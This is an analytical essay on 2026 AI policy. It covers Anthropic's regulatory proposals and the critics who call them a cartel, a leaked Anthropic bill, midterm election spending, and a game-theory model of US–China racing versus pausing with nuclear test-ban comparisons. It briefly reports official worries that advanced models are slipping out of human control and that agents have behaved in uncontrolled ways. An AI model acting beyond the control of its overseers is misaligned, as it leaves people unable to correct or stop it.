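The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that pacing would protect the leading companies from competition. New companies couldn't afford to comply, and cheap open-weight models might suffer too. The leaders would get a narrow antitrust waiver to discuss safety. They could also spend less on training without fear that a more aggressive rival would overtake them, which would help OpenAI and Musk's company because both are losing money.

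The argument about spending is plausible. A joint slowdown could raise the leaders' profits even if none of them cared about safety, because they could sell each model for longer before replacing it. But companies that had agreed only to train more slowly would still compete on price, unlike an ordinary cartel, which raises prices by selling less. Anthropic also needs relief from spending less than its rivals do. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes it as winning the race, with two consecutive profitable quarters.

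Karpf, who studies technology and politics, thinks Amodei believes what he says. But he objects that all the proposals benefit Anthropic, that the company will revise any that get in its way, and that Amodei wants the government to require practices Anthropic already follows. He also doubts that embedded evaluators could stay independent. He argues that if they earn a fifth of what the staff beside them earn, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company, and if they earn as much, the money will come from people invested in Anthropic. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that those supervisors are effective only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines.

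The evaluators' connections add to this worry. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but The American Conservative reports that part of its funding came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation co-founded by Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

Both critics assume self-interest but infer opposite faults from it. The American Conservative expects rules too heavy for newcomers, while Karpf expects oversight too weak to restrain Anthropic. A company could want both, but a critic who would accept either as proof of selfishness is making the mistake Sen described, because no proposal could then count against the theory that the company is selfish.

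Amodei says that hampering smaller companies "has never been our intent", and that the rules Anthropic has supported fall entirely or disproportionately on frontier companies. The licensing in his November outline partly answers Karpf. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei also wrote that nobody should trust big technology companies to regulate themselves, and that obeying a new AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits. A purely self-interested company would have wanted that protection.

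### Would the rules catch small companies?

Regulation favours large companies when complying costs a small company as much as a large one. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That is $200 million a year, or about 0.3 per cent of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. The same bill would take 40 per cent of the revenue of a company earning $500 million. Evaluating a smaller company should cost less, but probably not 130 times less. A company trying to keep out newcomers would therefore have no reason to ask for them to be exempt, but Anthropic did so in June.

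The technology investor David Sacks says that a bill Anthropic drafted would cover start-ups because it treats any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations as a frontier model, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). SB 53 and the RAISE Act set the threshold at 10²⁶, and HotAir puts today's leading models at about 10²⁷. On chips that do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second and rent for $2 an hour, 10²⁵ calculations cost about $14 million, which many start-ups could afford. But the threshold would matter much less if the bill applied only to large companies. The law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the bill as turning the June framework into law, and that framework includes a minimum company size. Sacks would have a good case if the final text dropped that requirement.

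Amodei's proposals on China would help Anthropic more directly. He wants to block exports of chips and chip-making equipment, end remote access from China to data centres, and crack down on distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. These measures would hold back rivals whose open-weight models cost as little as a thirtieth of the price, and would cost Anthropic little because it doesn't sell chips. Amodei says a longer American lead would leave room to be careful. Stigler's theory and the race explanation both predict these proposals. Anthropic's refusal to sell to Chinese-based companies is harder to explain with Stigler's theory, because it gives up revenue.

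### State laws and election money

How a company acts when a bill is close to passing is better evidence of its motives than an essay. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024. Anthropic first asked for amendments to limit enforcement before any harm had occurred, then told California's governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Both companies were more supportive of the later laws, which carried much smaller fines. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and both companies spoke in favour of the RAISE Act when New York's governor signed it, while asking for a federal law.

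That pattern fits a company that wants to look responsible while giving up little. Amodei answers that Anthropic argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed, at a time when supporting regulation was politically risky (Mowshowitz reprints his statement). In its June framework, Anthropic also asks for fines tied to global revenue, which would be far larger than California's. But once SB 53 was law, the company wrote a separate, weaker safety framework to comply with it. Nathan Calvin says this framework contains no binding rules on models Anthropic uses internally. Amodei defends this as necessary flexibility.

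Both sides also spent heavily on the 2026 elections. Public First, which Anthropic helped to fund, spent more than $63 million to elect supporters of stricter oversight, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Leading the Future, which favours light federal rules, spent at least $54 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife together gave it $25 million (HR NEWS, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*, 2026).

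The two groups' most expensive clash was over Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Leading the Future's network spent about $8 million against him, and an Anthropic-backed committee spent about $15 million for him. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* reported that he lost the primary by 39 per cent to 35. Anthropic's spending matched its public position and supported a candidate whose law binds Anthropic itself.

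OpenAI's case is less clear, because the gift was the Brockmans' own and a person can support national rules while opposing state ones. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reports that Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million in September, the month OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory rules. Meta withdrew $25 million of the $65 million it had put into politics, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Public opinion had also turned against the industry, so neither withdrawal shows that the donors had changed their minds.

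*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry self-regulator in the summer, and that Altman and Musk praised the idea. The New Indian Express reports that the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI then stopped a proposed self-regulator in August by telephoning the President and arguing that it would entrench the top three companies. If this was Hassabis's plan, Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, may have privately helped to stop a proposal he had publicly praised.

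### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates compared it with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) had introduced in July. The table draws on *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) and *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

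| | FRONTIER Act, July | Anthropic's draft, October | Amodei's outline, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Must meet official standards | Certify themselves; companies may pay them if the fee doesn't depend on the result | Come from the government or hold its licence |
| Blocking a model | Stronger emergency powers | The Commerce Department must convince a federal court that there is an imminent risk of a catastrophe on the scale SB 53 sets | An agency can block a model that lacks safeguards, even without imminent danger |
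| State laws on frontier AI | Mostly overridden | Mostly overridden; states also could not suspend a model over catastrophic risk | Mostly kept |

In June Anthropic had said that Congress should override state laws only with a federal law at least as strong as its own framework. Bores pointed out that the draft was weaker than the framework but would still override state laws. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law and AI, predicted that evaluators without licences would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. He also called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier companies had offered. The draft went further than the FRONTIER Act in some respects, with better provisions on security and on AI that automates AI research.

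Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the company had written the draft because lawmakers wanted to see its ideas from June in the form of a bill. He said the draft left out some newer ideas, and he promised to revise the wording on state laws. He also defended a meaningful legal standard, which he said would guard against abuse of the power to halt a model.

The draft is poor evidence for a cartel, because cheap audits and a rarely used power to block models would keep nobody out of the market. It looks more like a company protecting itself from the government. Besides banning it from Pentagon work, the Trump administration had forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and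 Troubling*, concluded that Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than it feared a government too weak to enforce rules on everyone. Bullock noted that someone who took safety seriously might also limit the government's powers if they didn't trust the president to use them responsibly. Such distrust would justify the court hearing, but not the self-certified evaluators or the override of state laws.

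Amodei's outline, six weeks later, was tougher on all three points in the table. By then he had admitted that the company could have handled the draft better. The outline may show what Anthropic wanted all along, or public criticism may have made it harder to ask for less. The next text its lobbyists give Congress will be better evidence than either document.

### Selfish sponsors and useful rules

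A selfish motive doesn't make a rule harmful. Suppose a rule earns its sponsor $500 million, costs its rivals $800 million, and cuts the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point, which is worth $1 billion. The benefits exceed the costs by $700 million. If the rule cut the chance by only a hundredth of a percentage point, worth $100 million, the costs would exceed the benefits by $200 million. The sponsor gains the same amount in both cases and would lobby just as hard.

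A company's motives for supporting a rule don't determine whether the rule works. Evaluators who certify themselves would be a weak check, whatever Anthropic's reasons for proposing them. DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, supported international limits on them in 1986, when it stood to profit from selling substitutes. Governments adopted limits the following year and later tightened them, and the ozone layer is recovering.

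## Do governments follow their incentives on AI?

DuPont's support mattered for the ozone layer only because governments were willing to act. A government's interest is harder to define than a company's. Outsiders can roughly judge what a company's owners want from its profit and share price, but the people who run a government want different things, including votes, office, money and security. In September 2026, Republican candidates in close races needed to distance themselves from the unpopular AI industry, while the White House wanted its investment. According to a Republican strategist in The Irish Times' *Maga base exasperated as Trump embraces AI* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was urging President Trump to adopt safeguards. Other conservatives complained that the investor David Sacks, who opposed a slowdown, had too much influence over Trump. Meanwhile, the Pentagon was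 fighting Anthropic in court over limits on its use of Claude.

Realists in international relations set these differences aside and treat the state as one actor. Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that states have no world government to protect them, so each must secure its own survival and watch how strong its rivals are. On this view, who is president matters little. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Katzke and Futerman apply this reasoning to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. They conclude that two rational states would both prefer to cooperate, because a race raises the risk of war and of losing control of the AI, but each would race if it expected the other to.

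Public choice theorists explain policy by the incentives of the people in government. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock assumed in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) that people pursue their own ends in politics much as they do in markets. Suppose a slowdown would cost a country $100 billion this year and prevent $150 billion of expected harm, spread evenly over the next ten years. A state that counted all of that harm would slow down. A president who leaves office in two years and counts only the harm prevented by then would see a benefit of $30 billion and refuse. Public choice theorists therefore expect policy to change with elections, donors and advisers, whereas realists expect it to change with the balance of power.

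### A race between two states

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, take the realist approach. Most of them work at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and two belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely. In their model a leading state and a lagging one each choose to race or to pause. If the winner raced, there is a 15 per cent chance that it loses control of its system, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. If the winner paused, there is none, but pausing makes a state slower. Four quantities decide what each state should do:

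- the capability gap, Δ, which is how far the leader is ahead;
- the winner's advantage, *W*, which runs from 0, where the loser shares fully in the benefits, to 1, where it gets nothing;
- the cost of losing control, *C*, which falls on both states and is measured against a safe win worth 1;
- technological uncertainty, *σ*, which stands for doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. (In the formulas somebody always wins, so *σ* works more like the part that luck plays in choosing the winner.)

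In the company race models of Armstrong and colleagues, a disaster is no worse than the worst possible defeat by a rival. In this model, *C*, the harm from losing control of AI, can be any size, so a state may fear that outcome far more than it fears losing the race.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

*P* = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/*σ*)).

If only one races, its odds of winning are multiplied by e^(0.15/*σ*). Take a gap of 0.2, an uncertainty of 0.1 and a winner's advantage of 1. The leader then wins 88 per cent of the time when both pause, which leaves the laggard 12 per cent. By racing against a leader that pauses, the laggard raises its chance to 38 per cent. Its expected payoff from pausing is 0.12, and from racing it is

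0.38 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*).

The laggard races when *C* is below about 3.6 and pauses when it is higher. Racing is worth 0.21 to the laggard when *C* is 2, but only 0.09 when *C* is 4. By the same reasoning, the leader will pause even against a racing laggard once *C* passes about 1.4, because it would probably win anyway and would rather win safely.

| Situation | What the states do | Where it occurs in the example |
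|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | *C* below 1.4 |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | *C* from 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | *C* above 3.6 |
| Trust | Each pauses if it expects the other to, and otherwise races | Not at this gap; if the states are level, *C* from 1.6 to 8.9 |

So a pause can serve a selfish state, as Roussel and colleagues set out to show. In their example, though, one state still wins after both hold back, and the leader's 0.88 is its chance of a safe victory later. The example supports slowing down to build the technology safely, but it offers little evidence about a permanent ban, under which both states would give up that victory.

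The laggard's threshold moves a good deal when the other quantities change.

| Change to the example | *C* at which the laggard joins a pause |
|---|---|
| None | 3.6 |
| Luck matters more (*σ* of 0.2) | 1.6 |
| Less at stake in winning (*W* of 0.7) | 2.2 |
| Leader twice as far ahead (Δ of 0.4) | 4.1 |

The last row bears on Amodei's wish to slow AI down while tightening controls on chips for China. The New Indian Express objected that, in this model, a laggard stops racing when it fears a catastrophe, not when its chips run short. The numbers support this objection. A wider gap even makes the laggard slightly harder to persuade to stop, because it has less to gain from a safe race that it will almost certainly lose. But the wider gap also makes its racing less dangerous. At a *C* of 2, the chance that a racing laggard wins the race and then loses control of its AI falls from 5.7 to 1.1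 per cent. Chip controls therefore look sensible if China will never pause, but rather counterproductive for anyone hoping that it will.

### Trump in September and November

On 13 September, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump rejected the idea. He said the United States was ahead of China and should stay there, because "whoever wins AI wins" (WSVN's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). In a telephone call played to a conference audience, he also told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that "the whole thing is a hoax" (Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*). In the model's terms, he put *W* close to 1 and the danger close to zero, and racing is the rational choice for someone with those beliefs.

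Votes don't explain Trump's position well. Almost two thirds of Americans shared the fears he was dismissing, The Irish Times reported, and his own pollster had warned candidates that unqualified support for data centres was a losing position. Candidates who had to face voters moved the other way. Mike Rogers, whom Trump had endorsed for the Senate in Michigan, said that "we must slow down development of AI". Public choice theory would predict this split, since the Constitution bars Trump from a third term and Rogers needed to win in November, but Trump also wanted his party to keep Congress. Conservatives who disagreed with him blamed his advisers, or an economy that had come to depend on AI spending. *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?* (Smith, 2025) reports a simpler reason from an administration official, that Trump's interest grew when he saw how much the companies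 could invest. Each of these explanations is plausible, but together they could account for almost any decision he made, which is the weakness Sen found in theories of self-interest that are not specified beforehand.

Trump's tone on AI had changed by November. Three days after Republicans lost both houses of Congress, he told CBS "I don't mind guardrails" and said he was open to working on them with Democrats (The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*). Democrats had campaigned on restricting data centres, and The Week's *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI centres a major factor in their choice.

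Trump's beliefs about the risk had hardly changed. In the same interview, he said it was "not nearly as real" as people claimed (Freedom Bunker's *Trump Unloads On 60 Minutes*, 2026). The payoffs had hardly changed either, since he still refused to put the country in "a deep second position" behind China. That leaves domestic politics as the explanation for his shift, mostly by elimination, and the direct evidence for it is thin. Asked to explain the defeat, Trump blamed the war with Iran, petrol prices, poor messaging and candidates whom voters disliked (CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript*, 2026). That week he also wrote that he stood 100 per cent behind "super intelligence" (Lidovky.cz's *Budu spolupracovat se státy, které chtějí zbohatnout díky AI, napsal Trump*). The shift was also smaller than the headlines suggested, because he had already said "We can put guardrails" on 13 September,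 while rejecting a slowdown.

Reports differ on what Trump said on 19 November at a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation", while Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) has "globalist" in place of "robust". If he said "robust", he was rejecting strict domestic rules as well, but if he said "globalist", he may have objected mainly to international ones, and a bargain with Democrats remained possible. Both reports say he then rejected anything that would "control and stifle" the technology, so the safer reading is that he would accept only light rules.

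Trump did describe a way to manage the danger when he told CBS that the Justice Department had warned the head of one of the big AI companies to get ready for jail. He agreed when the interviewer said that the executive had then changed everything. In September he had called himself the only guardrail AI needed, according to The Irish Times' *Donald Trump says attempts to limit artificial intelligence* (2026). A president who cares about his own power has a reason to prefer such threats to a statute, which would bind him too and remain in force under his successor. Realism doesn't explain that preference, because a state is equally safe whether a president or a law restrains its companies, provided both work.

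### China's objections and its warnings

China's first response to Amodei was hostile. The Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Communist Party, called his proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as Alberto Romero reported in his newsletter, The Algorithmic Bridge. In November *Qiushi*, the party's journal of theory, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that the most advanced models were starting to slip out of human control and that rapidly self-improving AI might threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, knew of no stronger language on the subject in a publication of that standing.

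The two positions are compatible, so this need not be a change of mind. Amodei's plan combined a slowdown with measures that would keep China behind, and those payoffs are enough to explain the refusal. A Chinese official could believe everything Amodei wrote about losing control and still reject the plan, just as the laggard in the model may refuse a pause that leaves it a 2 per cent chance of winning.

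Beliefs had probably been shifting for longer. Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted in May that China had begun investing more in safety, and that Shanghai AI Lab was running its own tests for extreme risks and getting results much like Anthropic's. In the summer President Xi Jinping said that AI must always stay under human control and backed laws, monitoring and early-warning systems, according to 24hod.sk's *Trump odmieta medzinárodné regulácie AI. Bojí sa, že ohrozia jeho superinteligenciu* (2026). The *Qiushi* essay went further than Xi in the same direction.

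Domestic politics is the hardest part to judge, since China has no contested national elections and its leaders argue in private. The essay's intended readers may have been the officials who will have to enforce new rules, or the US government. It did not commit the Chinese government to anything. If a Chinese company held back a finished model on official orders, that would be much better evidence.

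China may also not be running the race that the model describes. A reader of Moral Weights' *The Selfish Moratorium*, a summary by the Leuven researchers, objected that Chinese planners care mostly about spreading cheap models and putting AI into industry. If so, Beijing sees less advantage in being first than Washington does, and the model is wrong to use the same *W* for both states.

### A hotline that costs nobody a lead

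On 25 September, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The two governments' announcements differed slightly. By the American account, the two sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese State Council kept writing "AI" (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Berkowitz pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would count (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

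Trump and Xi agreed in May to hold these talks, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, so the breach of Hugging Face in July cannot have started them. But it may have changed their purpose. In May, Bessent wanted a protocol to stop non-state groups from exploiting powerful models, the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Инструмент не для всех* (2026) reported. By September he was also talking about agents that behaved in uncontrolled ways, according to the news site Arab48 (2026). This is the clearest evidence in the American record that a belief about risk changed after an accident, though it rests on two short statements by one official.

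Bessent also gave a reason based on payoffs, saying in May that the United States was able to seek an agreement because its companies were winning. A leader in the Leuven model would reason similarly. But an incident channel doesn't slow anyone down, and two states racing as hard as they could would still want to avoid mistaking a runaway agent for an attack. The agreement is therefore consistent with all four situations in the model and doesn't show which one the two countries are in. In Shenzhen in November, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some joint guardrails, but he gave no details.

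### Banning the tests that others could see

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain faced a similar problem with nuclear tests. They signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963, agreeing in Article I not to test in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water, but they left out underground tests. Other countries could detect the debris from atmospheric tests from far away, while a small underground test was hard to tell from an earthquake without inspecting the site. Khrushchev had offered Kennedy two or three inspections a year in a letter of 19 December 1962. American negotiators had been asking for eight to ten and later came down to seven, but the two sides never agreed on a number.

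The Leuven example shows why detection matters so much. With *C* at 1, both states race, although both would do better if both paused. Suppose they agree to pause, and the leader will resume racing if it catches the laggard cheating. Cheating is worth 0.26 to the laggard if the leader doesn't notice, and −0.05 if the leader finds out early enough to race as well. Keeping the agreement is worth 0.12. The laggard therefore keeps it as long as its chance of being caught in time is above 46 per cent, even though neither state has become less selfish or more afraid.

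Monitoring works here only because the leader would actually resume racing. If *C* were 2, the leader would fear a catastrophe enough to keep pausing whatever the laggard did, so it would need some other penalty, such as trade sanctions.

By 1963, beliefs about the danger had changed as well as verification. The Cuban missile crisis had brought the two powers close to war the previous October, and people were alarmed about fallout in milk. The ban also required little sacrifice from the Americans and the Soviets, who went on testing underground until the early 1990s. France and China, which had not signed, went on testing in the atmosphere.

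AI is closer to the underground tests, because it is hard to monitor from outside. According to The New Indian Express, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks exactly like one where it is answering questions about recipes. Amodei accepts that an agreement with China would need very strict checks, which could take years to build (Știrile ProTV's *Trump respinge avertismentele privind pericolele AI şi spune că riscurile sunt exagerate*). If the test ban is a guide, the two countries will agree first on what they can already observe, which may not be what matters most.

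### Who decides how large the danger is?

Raising *C* from 1 to 4 in the Leuven example, with nothing else changed, turns a race into a pause. Beliefs about risk explain much of what states will do, and a payoff table takes those beliefs as given. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge this. They give both states the same *C* and leave differing beliefs, and the political contests inside each country, to later research. They argue that governments increasingly see the danger, but the official steps they cite date from 2023 and 2024, before Trump returned to office.

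Their model also leaves out the belief, which seems to matter in Washington, that an American victory is the safe one. In the model, every state that races has the same 15 per cent chance of losing control. Jay Clayton, the intelligence chief who leads Trump's AI task force, thinks being first will "better enable us to address those risks" (Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task force* (2026)). For someone who believes an American victory is the safe one, a greater fear of catastrophe is a reason to go faster.

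Incentives may partly shape beliefs like Clayton's. A government whose economy leans on AI investment has a motive to find the danger small, while people who want a pause are tempted to find it large. The New Indian Express notes that a large enough *C* will justify any pause, and that those who want the pause supply the number. Some campaigners have stopped arguing about humanity's losses and appeal to President Trump's self-interest instead. The Irish Times reports that they have told him an AI able to hack the financial system could wipe out his family's fortune overnight.

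Clayton's task force has 120 days to report on the risks of AI and the harm that excessive regulation might do, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. If the task force finds that the danger is greater than Trump has said, and he still wants only light rules, a sincere belief that the danger is small will be a less plausible explanation for his policy.
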